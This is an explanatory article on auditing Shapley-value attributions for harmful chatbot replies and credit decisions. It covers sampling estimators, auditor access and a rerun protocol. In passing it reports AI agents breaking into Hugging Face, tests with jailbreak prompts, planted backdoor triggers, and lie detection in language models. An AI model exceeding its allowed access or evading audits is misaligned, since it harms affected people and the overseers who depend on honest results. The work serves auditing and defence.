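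Mitchell and colleagues compared five existing sampling methods on ordinary prediction tasks, using six data tables and tree models with known Shapley values. Reversed orders were the most accurate in every experiment. Their version of stratified sampling needs at least 2n² contributions, which is 200 for ten features but 5,000 for fifty, so they left it out for the two widest tables. They also extended reversal to larger sets of 2(n − 1) balanced orders, which improved on simple reversal in all six problems as the number of samples grew. However, they avoided language tasks because Shapley values with so many features are hard to compute and interpret.

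Both reversal and stratification keep the estimate unbiased, because the reverse of a random order is also a random order and a feature is equally likely to occupy any position. An order and its reverse aren't independent, so the auditor should average each pair and count it as one observation when computing the standard error.

### Leverage SHAP and its guarantee

Pairing also works well for regression estimators. According to *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024), Ian Covert and Su-In Lee showed that it substantially improves KernelSHAP. Musco and Witter's own method, Leverage SHAP, uses pairing, samples every coalition size equally often (unlike KernelSHAP), and never scores the same coalition twice. Of these three features, pairing mattered most, reducing the squared error by a factor of about four or more at every sample size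 they tried.

Across eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the standard software package's optimized KernelSHAP, which already uses pairing. On a table of crime rates, with ten queries per feature, it reduced the average squared error from 2.3% to 1.4% of the squared size of the true values.

Leverage SHAP also comes with a guarantee about how closely its additive function fits the scores of all the coalitions. With a number of queries on the order of

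n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ),

the misfit is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible misfit, with probability 1 − δ. The squared error of the Shapley values is then at most εγ times their squared size. Here γ measures how badly even the best additive fit misses the scores, relative to the size of the fit after the auditor subtracts an equal share for every feature.

γ is 0.74 for the three-segment prompt and 12.8 for harm that requires five of ten segments together. Reaching the same relative accuracy in the second case requires an ε about 17 times smaller, which makes the second term of the formula about 17 times larger. So the guarantee is weakest for the prompts on which a pairwise proxy does badly. It also omits the formula's constant factor, so an auditor can't use it to calculate a sample size.

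The DistilBERT reviews give a more practical comparison. With 1,440 of the 16,384 coalitions, permutation sampling had a typical error of about 0.025 per token, Leverage SHAP 0.009, OddSHAP 0.007 and Regression MSR 0.006. A learned proxy still helped, but Leverage SHAP achieved most of the improvement over permutation sampling without one.

Leverage SHAP isn't unbiased, although its estimate becomes exact once it has scored every coalition. Mayer and Wüthrich point out that "unbiased" doesn't apply to KernelSHAP, because some samples contain too few different coalitions for the regression to have a single answer. Covert and Lee proposed an unbiased version of KernelSHAP but found it less accurate than the original. An auditor who needs an unbiased estimate is probably better off with reversed orders or Regression MSR.

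### More samples, or an unresolved ranking

Sometimes the sensible choice is to draw more samples. Plain permutation sampling is unbiased at any sample size fixed in advance, and it doesn't depend on the form of the target. Worst-case guarantees can require far more samples than necessary, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko's formula did. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) gives a formula by which a prompt with fifty segments and a harm score between 0 and 1 needs about 76,000 orders to keep the total error (the square root of the summed squared errors) below 0.1 with 95% probability. But if each contribution had the same variance as segment A's, about 300 orders would bring the typical total error down to 0.1. The auditor can use the variances from the pilot to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

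Mayer and Wüthrich derive a formula for KernelSHAP's standard errors, which an auditor can estimate from a single run. In an example with four features, the formula matched the spread of 1,000 simulated runs well, even with only 256 sampled coalitions.

If each reply is slow, choosing the coalitions carefully may be worth the extra computation. ShapleIG picks each coalition based on the earlier scores, and its successor, ShapleyOG, cuts the computing overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. Rundel and colleagues report that ShapleyOG was more accurate on average than the best methods with a fixed sampling plan, given the same total computing time, when each score took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand scores were enough. However, both ShapleIG and ShapleyOG can give biased estimates when the budget is limited.

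If the budget runs out before a rank test can separate two nearly tied features, the auditor should publish the estimates and standard errors and report the order of the two as unresolved.

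## What access and records does a rerun need?

A second auditor can rerun an attribution only if the version of the target model that produced the harmful output still exists and they can query it, often thousands of times. A bank's own auditors can usually arrange both for a credit model. Outsiders who investigate a chatbot depend on its provider, which decides who may query which version and for how long.

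### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by how much of the system an auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor writes inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each token. White-box access covers the whole model, including its gradients and weights (the numbers it learned in training). The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, where the auditor can run any computation on the model through the provider's systems but can't copy the weights.

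| Access | Proxies it allows | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Trees or linear functions fitted to scored coalitions, or a smaller model | Decoding noise stays in every score |
| Output probabilities | The same | The auditor can avoid most decoding noise |
| Gradients | Also a Taylor expansion | Little else |
| Weights | Also a compressed copy of the target | The auditor can preserve the version and control the server |

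Output probabilities allow a value function with almost no randomness, though they don't add a new kind of proxy. The auditor can compute the log probability that the model would write the original toxic reply, word for word, given only the segments in S, instead of sampling replies and judging them. This doesn't measure toxicity itself, so a coalition that makes the model produce an equally toxic reply in different words would get a low score. The provider's interface also has to return probabilities for text the auditor supplies, not only for text the model has just written.

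With gradients, an auditor can in principle build ControlSHAP's Taylor proxy. But a chatbot's harm score usually comes from a classifier applied to the finished reply, and the random choice of each token has no derivative. The auditor would need a smoother value function, such as a log probability, and deleting a segment would still be a large change for a Taylor approximation. Gradients are therefore probably less useful for a chatbot than for a credit model.

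An auditor with the weights can round them to fewer digits to make a proxy that takes less compute to run. The proxy's refusals should track the target's more closely than an unrelated small model's would, but the auditor still has to check this in a pilot. The main benefit of having the weights is that the auditor can still rerun the audit after the provider retires the model.

### How much access is enough?

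Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model has far more possible inputs than anyone can test. An auditor who sees only outputs can't study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can also change the outputs on those tests without fixing the underlying flaw.

A Shapley attribution concerns one prompt and its coalitions, so the number of possible inputs matters less than whether the provider filters prompts. If a filter blocks some coalitions of the three-segment prompt, the Shapley values reflect the filter and the model together, and the outputs may not show which of the two reacted.

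Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much different kinds of access help. They trained small neural networks to perform three kinds of audit, and varied the information available to each network, its number of queries and its size.

In one audit, the network estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Giving it access to the classifier's internal layers reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the network was large enough to use them. A Shapley value is also a difference between averages of a model's outputs, so more queries should help more than access to the internal layers. This evidence is indirect because the classifiers had only five input features.

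The result was very different when the network had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response or its response to another input. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the network rated a swapped response as more suspicious than an honest one. With only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions, the figure stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and access to all the internal layers added about another 0.11.

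Internal access also helped detect lies by four language models with published weights. A network given one internal layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than one given 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. But with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies missing from the training data.

An auditor who has only outputs may be able to estimate a Shapley value precisely without being able to tell whether those outputs came from the deployed model.

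### What evaluators get now

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says the company now gives employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the findings but can require redactions in predefined categories, and that Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

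Redactions can prevent readers from rechecking a finding. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it disclosed which important evidence it had to leave out.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. Depending on the assessment, the terms can include access to source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Researchers who spoke to NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought this fell well short of the employee-like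 access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

Neither company appears to have promised outside auditors repeated queries to a frozen version after an incident. The closest provision seems to be METR's permission to sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. A checkpoint doesn't change, so METR could query the same one as often as its access allows. In June, OpenAI also gave METR access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did that work under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published post (METR, 2026). A second auditor would need access to the same checkpoint later.

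The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show how hard a rerun could be. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, starting in early December 2026. They can use some of their own tools and ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. The staff can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay of four months for six people, with the right to explain publicly what limited the work.

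These programs mostly concern misaligned behavior and the tests and monitors meant to catch it, so an auditor who wants to explain one toxic reply might not qualify for any of them. Even a serious incident doesn't guarantee access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved.

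That break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting either. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, which Goyal and colleagues describe as narrowly defined around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. A single toxic reply would hardly qualify. When a lender refuses a loan, Regulation B requires it to give reasons that match the factors it considered, which is at least a practical motive for keeping good records. If a second run produces different factors, the lender will have trouble defending the reasons it gave from the first.

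### A protocol for the rerun

Before the main run, the auditor should write down and date the following:

1. The frozen model version, any filters around it, and how long the provider will keep it available. For a language model, add the temperature and other decoding settings.
2. The exact input and output, including earlier turns, retrieved documents and any hidden instructions that the provider adds to the prompt.
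3. The value function and baseline, with the boundaries of every segment and the rule for removing one.
4. The harm judge and its version. If the judge is a language model, include its full instructions.
5. The sampling scheme, including the number of replies per coalition and whether the auditor reuses saved replies.
6. The proxy, as a file that another auditor can run, with its exact Shapley values. If the auditor will fit it during the audit, record the fitting code and the rule for splitting the sample.
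7. The rule for c, such as fixing it at 1 or estimating it from a pilot.
8. The query budget, and what the auditor will report if it runs out.
9. The method for computing standard errors, the sources of variation they cover, and the largest standard error the auditor will accept.
10. The agreement criterion, with one test for the values and a separate one for the top features.

The auditor can keep a file confidential and still prove later that it hasn't changed, by publishing its cryptographic hash. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and any edit to the file would change it.

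Leaving hidden instructions out of the features changes the attributions. Suppose a hidden instruction and the user's topic together add 0.6 to the toxicity, and neither adds anything alone. If the auditor treats both as features, each gets 0.3. But if the auditor can't see the instruction, it stays in place for every coalition and the topic gets the full 0.6. A second auditor who also can't see the instruction would reproduce that result.

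A second auditor has to keep the model, input, value function, baseline and judge the same, because these define the Shapley values. The sampling scheme, proxy and rule for c can change. A rerun with a different proxy can catch a mistake in the first proxy's Shapley values.

After the run, the auditor should publish a table with one row per query. For twenty segments, each row needs twenty zeros or ones to show which were present, plus the harm score and the number of the segment order the query belongs to. Anyone can recompute the attribution and its standard errors from this table, even if the provider redacts all the prompts and replies. The table can't prove that the scores are genuine, so an independent rerun still needs access to the model.

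### How many queries would twenty segments take?

Suppose each auditor wants a standard error of 0.02 for the leading segments of a twenty-segment prompt. Two estimates could then differ by up to 0.055 and still pass the agreement test. Suppose also that a leading segment's contributions vary as much as segment A's did in the three-segment prompt, with a variance of 0.0589. Each auditor then needs 0.0589/0.02² orders, which rounds up to 148.

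Each order takes 21 scores if the auditor adds the segments one at a time. If scores are repeatable, the empty and full prompts need scoring only once, which leaves 19 new scores per order and a total of 2,814. The table gives this total and the totals for random replies. The random-reply totals use the noise levels from the three-segment example and fresh replies for each order. The proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the target before decoding noise.

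| How the auditor scores a coalition | Replies without a proxy | Replies with a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable reply | 2,814 | 534 |
| Random reply, graded score | 5,544 | 3,045 |
| Random reply, yes-or-no mark | 12,894 | 10,395 |

One incident takes roughly 3,000 replies without a proxy if the model's replies are repeatable, and 10,000 to 13,000 if each score is a single yes-or-no mark. At one reply per second, that is between 47 minutes and about three and a half hours. An independent rerun needs the same number of replies again. These figures depend heavily on the assumed variance, which the auditor should replace with a pilot estimate.

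The best-case figure of 534 replies is a little optimistic. It covers only 28 orders, so the auditor's estimate of the standard error could easily be off by 14%. Running 100 orders would take 1,902 replies and bring the standard error down to about 0.011. The first auditor also has to run the pilot, which takes 950 replies for 50 orders. A second auditor who uses the published proxy file can skip it.

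### Choosing a proxy after seeing the results

Any proxy, even a poor one, leaves the estimate unbiased if the auditor fixes it beforehand. The estimate can be biased if the auditor tries several proxies and picks one after seeing the corrected estimates. This is more tempting than trying several random seeds, because each new seed requires new replies from the target, while a new proxy only requires recalculating from existing replies.

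Even a choice between two estimates can bias the reported value. In the three-segment prompt with 100 orders, suppose the auditor computes A's value both without a correction and with the proxy g, then reports whichever is larger. The reported value will be 0.0093 too high on average, which is more than the corrected estimate's standard error of 0.0067. More orders would shrink the bias and the standard error at the same rate, so the bias would remain larger.

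An auditor who wants a particular answer can distort the result more by using useless proxies. With c fixed at 1, a proxy unrelated to the target adds random error to the estimate. For a segment of a longer prompt with the same Shapley value and variance as A, an auditor could try twenty such proxies, each as variable as the target and unrelated to the others, and keep the highest result from 100 orders. The reported value would then average about 0.279 instead of 0.233. If c is estimated from the sample instead, it is close to zero for a useless proxy, so each proxy would typically move the estimate only about a tenth as far.

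A rerun with the same proxy file and fresh orders wouldn't share this bias, because the proxy would be fixed before the new orders are drawn. But the useless proxy also inflates both standard errors to 0.034, so the agreement test allows a difference of up to 0.095, and the rerun would pass more than 80% of the time. The protocol therefore sets a maximum standard error and fixes the proxy in advance.

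Picking the proxy with the smallest estimated standard error is much safer. If the contributions are normally distributed, their average is independent of their spread, so this choice doesn't favor high or low values. The published standard error will be somewhat too small, because the auditor selected the smallest of several. The auditor can avoid this by comparing proxies only on pilot orders, which the corrected estimate already leaves out.

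### Checking a provider's own explanation

Sometimes the provider computes the attribution itself, and everyone else sees only the result. But the provider has an interest in that result. A chatbot company would presumably rather blame the user's text than its own hidden instructions, and a lender would rather cite late payments than a factor that stands in for race.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies whether outsiders can catch a dishonest explanation by pooling the decisions and explanations they receive. The auditor has a random sample of cases, the model's decision on each, and the provider's explanation of each decision. Each explanation gives a simple rule and the region of similar cases where the rule is supposed to match the model. The auditor tries to estimate how often the rules fail to match the model within their regions.

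They prove a lower bound on the number of cases the auditor needs that grows as the regions get smaller. To test a rule, the auditor needs other cases that fall inside its region. If a region covers one case in a thousand, the auditor has to collect about a thousand cases to expect one inside it. With twenty independent features, a region that covers the middle half of each feature's range contains only about one case in a million. They also prove that a feasible number of cases is enough when the regions are reasonably large, but they find that regions are often far too small in practice.

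Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that their theorem doesn't directly cover Shapley values, which come with neither a region nor a rule. The theorem also assumes that the auditor can't choose the cases, but an auditor with query access can score any coalition and recompute the Shapley values.

Refused borrowers can't rerun the attributions by comparing their notices. If they know v(all) and v(none), they can check that each person's shares add up to the difference, but a provider could invent shares that pass. Verifying the shares requires scoring the coalitions in between, so a regulator who wants to do this should ask for query access as well as copies of the explanations.

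Query access alone doesn't guarantee a valid rerun, since a provider could treat an auditor's queries differently from ordinary ones. A copy of the weights held by a regulator or another third party would reduce this risk, provided someone had checked that the copy matched the deployed model.

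## Does a stable attribution show what caused the harm?

Two auditors who follow the same protocol on the same frozen model can agree on every Shapley value to three decimal places. Such agreement means their sampling error is small, but the values may still not show what caused the harm, because they depend on a value function chosen before sampling. A control variate can't correct a poor choice of value function, since it only brings the estimates closer to the Shapley values that function defines.

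### One prompt, three exact answers

So far, the auditor of the three-segment prompt has removed segments by deleting them. Suppose a second auditor instead replaces the angry persona (A) with a neutral instruction to write as an ordinary commenter. With the topic (B) alone, the reply scores 0.3 instead of 0.2, and the other scores stay the same. A's marginal contribution after B falls from 0.6 to 0.5, so its Shapley value becomes 0.5/6 + 0.4/3 = 0.217.

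A third auditor deletes the angry persona (A) and the plea for politeness (C) as before, but replaces the topic (B) with a harmless one, such as a football club. The prompt then still contains a topic for the persona's anger when B is absent. Suppose this raises v(A) from 0 to 0.5 and v(AC) from 0 to 0.3.

| Rule for removing segments | A (persona) | B (topic) | C (politeness) |
|---|---|---|---|
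| Delete every segment | 0.233 | 0.433 | −0.067 |
| Replace A with a neutral instruction | 0.217 | 0.467 | −0.083 |
| Replace B with a harmless topic | 0.450 | 0.250 | −0.100 |

Each row sums to 0.6, and each takes only eight scores, so none contains sampling error. If replies are repeatable, anyone can reproduce all three rows exactly. Yet the persona ranks first in the last row, while the topic ranks first in the other two. The last row compares the ethnic group with a football club, and the others compare it with no topic. An auditor who wants to know whether the model treats ethnic groups worse than other subjects probably wants the last row.

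### Filling the gaps in a credit record

For a credit model, the auditor can draw the removed values independently or draw values that fit the rest of the record, and ControlSHAP has a version for each. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call this choice a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They also point out that KernelSHAP is defined using draws that fit the rest of the record, but its algorithm draws independently. Two auditors who both report "SHAP values" may therefore be reporting different quantities.

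Drawing features independently creates records that couldn't exist, such as one whose utilization doesn't match its balance and credit limit. As Kumar and colleagues point out, the training data contained no such records, but the model's output on them still counts toward the Shapley values. Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminate on realistic records but behave differently on the artificial ones, so that the attributions look fair.

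Conditional draws, which fit the rest of the record, can give credit to features the model doesn't use, as they did for delinquency in the ControlSHAP example. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) reports the same effect on diabetes data. A linear model used three of ten features, but conditional draws also gave nonzero shares to the other seven.

The problem gets worse if the auditor takes the matching records straight from the data. When every value in the audited record is unique, any one value identifies the record. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model does, and an independent rerun would reproduce those shares exactly.

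Conditional attributions also depend on which columns the auditor includes. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, each with an average of zero, and an applicant has a value of 1 on both. Neither value changes the expected score until the other is known, so each feature gets half of the score. If the table also has a column that duplicates the second feature, the first feature gets two thirds and each copy gets a sixth. If the second feature is ethnic group and the duplicate is a neighborhood code that tracks it perfectly, ethnic group's share falls from a half to a sixth without any change in the model's decisions. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could differ for this reason.

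*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) shows that conditional attributions can also be manipulated by changing a model only where data are rare. The paper proposes a value function that depends on both the model's output and how likely the completed record is, and proves that it resists such changes. Two auditors who use it would also have to agree on an estimate of how likely each record is.

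### Is there a right Shapley value?

Sundararajan and Najmi's main objection is that Shapley's uniqueness theorem, the usual justification for his method, applies only once a game has been defined. An auditor first has to turn the model into a game, and there are many ways to do that, each with its own unique attribution.

Their solution is to use a fixed baseline and to state the conditions for the model itself instead of for v. For example, a feature the model ignores must get zero, and changing a feature's units must not change its share. They prove that only one method, which they call Baseline Shapley, meets all their conditions. The choice of baseline remains open, which they see as useful flexibility because a lender can, for instance, pick a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age gets no share and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. Because different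 baselines are allowed, the rerun protocol has to fix one in advance.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) raises a different objection, based on logic. It calls a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and shows that exact Shapley values can give a relevant feature zero and an irrelevant one a positive share. Here is a small made-up case, with two yes-or-no features and log odds as the score:

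| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| no | yes | 2 |
| no | no | −2 |

The audited record has "yes" for both features. Feature 1's "yes" guarantees a score of 1, whatever the value of feature 2. If unknown values are equally likely to be yes or no, the average score is 0.5. Revealing feature 1 first raises the expected score by 0.5, and revealing it second lowers the expected score by 0.5, from 1.5 to 1. Feature 1's Shapley value is therefore zero, and feature 2 gets the full 0.5 difference between the record's score and the average.

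*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives similar examples for models with continuous inputs. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces these failures to the usual value function, not Shapley's formula, and proposes a replacement based on logic. For an audit, the example matters mainly for how findings are worded. A zero share means that a feature's effects on the expected score cancel out, not that the feature has no effect.

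### What readers take the numbers to mean

Kumar and colleagues doubt that people read Shapley values correctly even when the values are exact. They cite a study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. They also give an example of a misleading but correct value. A model scores people by 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone with x = 1 gets a score of 2 and the average score is 0, so the Shapley value of x is 2. Any change in x would lower that person's score, but they might conclude from the Shapley value that a higher x would raise it.

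*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. With only one feature, the Shapley value is the score at the audited input minus the average score. In a flexible enough model, the score near that input could be rising, falling or flat without changing either number, because scores elsewhere can offset any effect on the average. The Shapley value therefore can't distinguish between the three cases.

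The theorem covers every method whose shares add up to the total and which treats the features of an additive model separately, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Suppose someone uses such an attribution to test whether raising a feature raises the score. In the worst case over a flexible class of models, the test's detection rate is no higher than its false alarm rate, so it does no better than guessing.

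Trained models might be easier to interpret than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and checked 20 inputs per network. In almost every test, SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing at predicting whether the output would rise with a feature or was sensitive to it at all. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

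They advise defining the question and then querying the model directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the auditor wants to know whether moving one feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random queries detect such sensitivity at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features that change together, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires about 20,000 queries.

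The theorem matters less when the auditor only wants to know what happens when segments are present or absent. It concerns small changes to features with many possible values, while a segment is either in or out, and the auditor scores those cases directly. But a similar limit applies to rewording. The topic's share of 0.433 doesn't show whether a slightly different topic would get a milder reply, so the auditor would have to test one.

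### What a single score hides

*TracLLM* (2025), a method for tracing a language model's output to passages in a long input, includes a proof that responsible passages get positive Shapley values both when the output needs all of them and when any one is enough. But the Shapley values can't show which case the auditor is looking at:

| Two passages | Score with either one alone | Score with both | Shapley values | Interaction |
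|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

Deleting one passage eliminates the harm in the top row, does nothing in the middle row and halves the harm in the bottom row. The last column distinguishes these cases. It is the score with both passages, minus the scores with each passage alone, plus the score with neither.

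With more features, the interaction between two of them can depend on what else is present. For A and B in the three-segment prompt, it is

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none) = 0.6

without the plea for politeness, and

v(ABC) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(C) = 0.4

with it. The Shapley interaction index averages such differences over the possible contexts, which gives 0.5 for A and B. It is −0.1 for each of the two pairs that include C. The persona and the topic are therefore harmful mostly in combination, which their separate shares of 0.233 and 0.433 don't reveal. A prompt whose segments simply added 0.233, 0.433 and −0.067 would have the same Shapley values and no interactions at all.

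Scores for single segments can also predict a language model's outputs poorly, as the ProxySPEX experiments showed. But reporting every interaction isn't always practical. Twenty segments have 190 pairs, and each pair's difference takes four scores instead of two, so decoding noise can enter in more places. An auditor could report interactions only for the few leading segments, if the protocol specifies this beforehand.

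### Tests where the responsible words are known

Researchers can check whether attributions find a real cause by adding a known cause to the prompt. In *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) wrote 240 neutral instructions that ended by telling the model it was a woman or a man, in order to trigger stereotyped answers. They then tested whether attributions picked out the gender word in three language models.

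The ConceptX method considers only words with substantial meaning and can replace words with neutral ones instead of deleting them. A word's score is the average similarity between the reply and a target text when the word is present, minus the average when it is absent. This score resembles a Shapley value but isn't identical to one. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half the cases for all three models. TokenSHAP, an earlier method that scores every token, did so in fewer than 10%.

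Part of that gap comes from the shorter list of candidates. A random ranking would put the gender word in the top two a third of the time among six meaningful words, but only a tenth of the time among twenty tokens. The known answer may also be wrong in some cases, because some replies may not have been biased at all. For those replies, a low rank for the gender word would be correct.

Amara and colleagues also tested harmful replies directly. They took 1,113 prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, removed the highest-attribution word from each, and had a separate model judge Mistral-7B's new replies.

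| Change to the prompt | Share of prompts that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Remove a random word | 38.3% |
| Remove TokenSHAP's top word | 31.2% |
| Remove ConceptX's top word (neutral replacement) | 28.1% |
| Remove ConceptX's top word (deletion) | 24.2% |
| Remove the word GPT-4o mini picks when asked | 23.3% |

The attributions clearly found words that mattered. But removing a random word did more than a third as well as the best ConceptX result, perhaps because some requests stopped making sense. Asking another model worked slightly better than any attribution. Deletion beat neutral replacement here, even though it leaves ungrammatical prompts, so more natural inputs don't guarantee a more useful attribution. A version of ConceptX that measured similarity to the word "harmful" did worse than both deletion and neutral replacement, at 31.5%.

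Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, checked attributions against a more certain answer. They planted a trigger in a tenth of the training examples for text classifiers, so that it would later force a wrong answer, and then inserted it three times into each test text. Each classifier was an ensemble that classifies many random subsets of a text's words and takes a majority vote. EnsembleSHAP scores a word by how often the subsets containing it produce the final answer, and Wang and Jia prove that this ranks words in the same order as the ensemble's Shapley values. The table shows how many of the planted triggers were among the ten highest-ranked words.

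| Texts | Sampled Shapley values | EnsembleSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 98.7% | 100% | 49.8% |
| Full film reviews | 60.8% | 93.2% | 8.8% |
| News items | 93.6% | 98.3% | 27.6% |

The weak Shapley result for full reviews may be largely due to sampling error. The budget of 1,000 queries covers about 45 random orders for a 21-word sentence but only about five for a 200-word review. A control variate might reduce this error. However, to save queries, Wang and Jia computed the sampled Shapley values for the underlying classifier instead of the ensemble, so some of the shortfall may come from explaining a different model.

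Results were worse when the cause was a harmful request hidden inside a longer prompt and the output to explain was a safety filter's decision to flag that prompt. For three ways of hiding the request, 65%, 31% and 14% of the ten words with the highest sampled Shapley values belonged to the request. For EnsembleSHAP, the figures were 66%, 43% and 38%. A trigger that works by itself is evidently much easier to find than a request spread over many words, and a real incident may look more like the second case.

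Tasks with exact Shapley values also provide some evidence. *SkillShapley* (2026) ranked blocks of an AI agent's written instructions. On three tasks, removing the highest-ranked blocks hurt performance faster than removing those ranked highest by simpler methods, including one-at-a-time deletion.

### What an audit report can claim

For the three-segment prompt, an auditor could write that the topic accounts for 0.433 of a toxicity score of 0.6 when segments are removed by deleting them, and name the model version and judge used. A second auditor can test every part of that statement. If the first auditor didn't say how segments were removed, the statement would become a claim about the topic in general, and the third row of the first table contradicts that claim.

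The attribution doesn't reveal anyone's intent. The angry persona gets 0.233 whether it came from a user who wanted abuse, a novelist writing a villain or a web page that the chatbot retrieved.

A stable attribution also does not identify what in training made the model respond as it did. In Wang and Jia's experiment, a perfect attribution points to the trigger word, but the word affects the output only because of the poisoned training examples. Finding those examples requires access to the training data and a different kind of analysis.

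Retraining can change the ranking even when the data stay the same. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if features are correlated, no ranking can reflect each model faithfully, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. They studied a feature's average importance across many inputs, but the explanation of a single decision could change in the same way. For example, a lender that retrains its model might give the same applicant a different main reason for a refusal. Rerunning the attribution on a frozen model wouldn't detect this.

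Shapley values can't settle whether a lender is legally at fault. Values computed with conditional draws can give a share to a factor the model doesn't use, so they seem a poor basis for the reasons that Regulation B requires. Even a correct list of factors doesn't show whether the lender was allowed to use them. A small share for ethnic group doesn't rule out discrimination either, since a duplicate column can shrink that share and manipulating the model can hide it. An auditor who suspects discrimination should also query the model with realistic records that differ only in the suspect feature and its close proxies.
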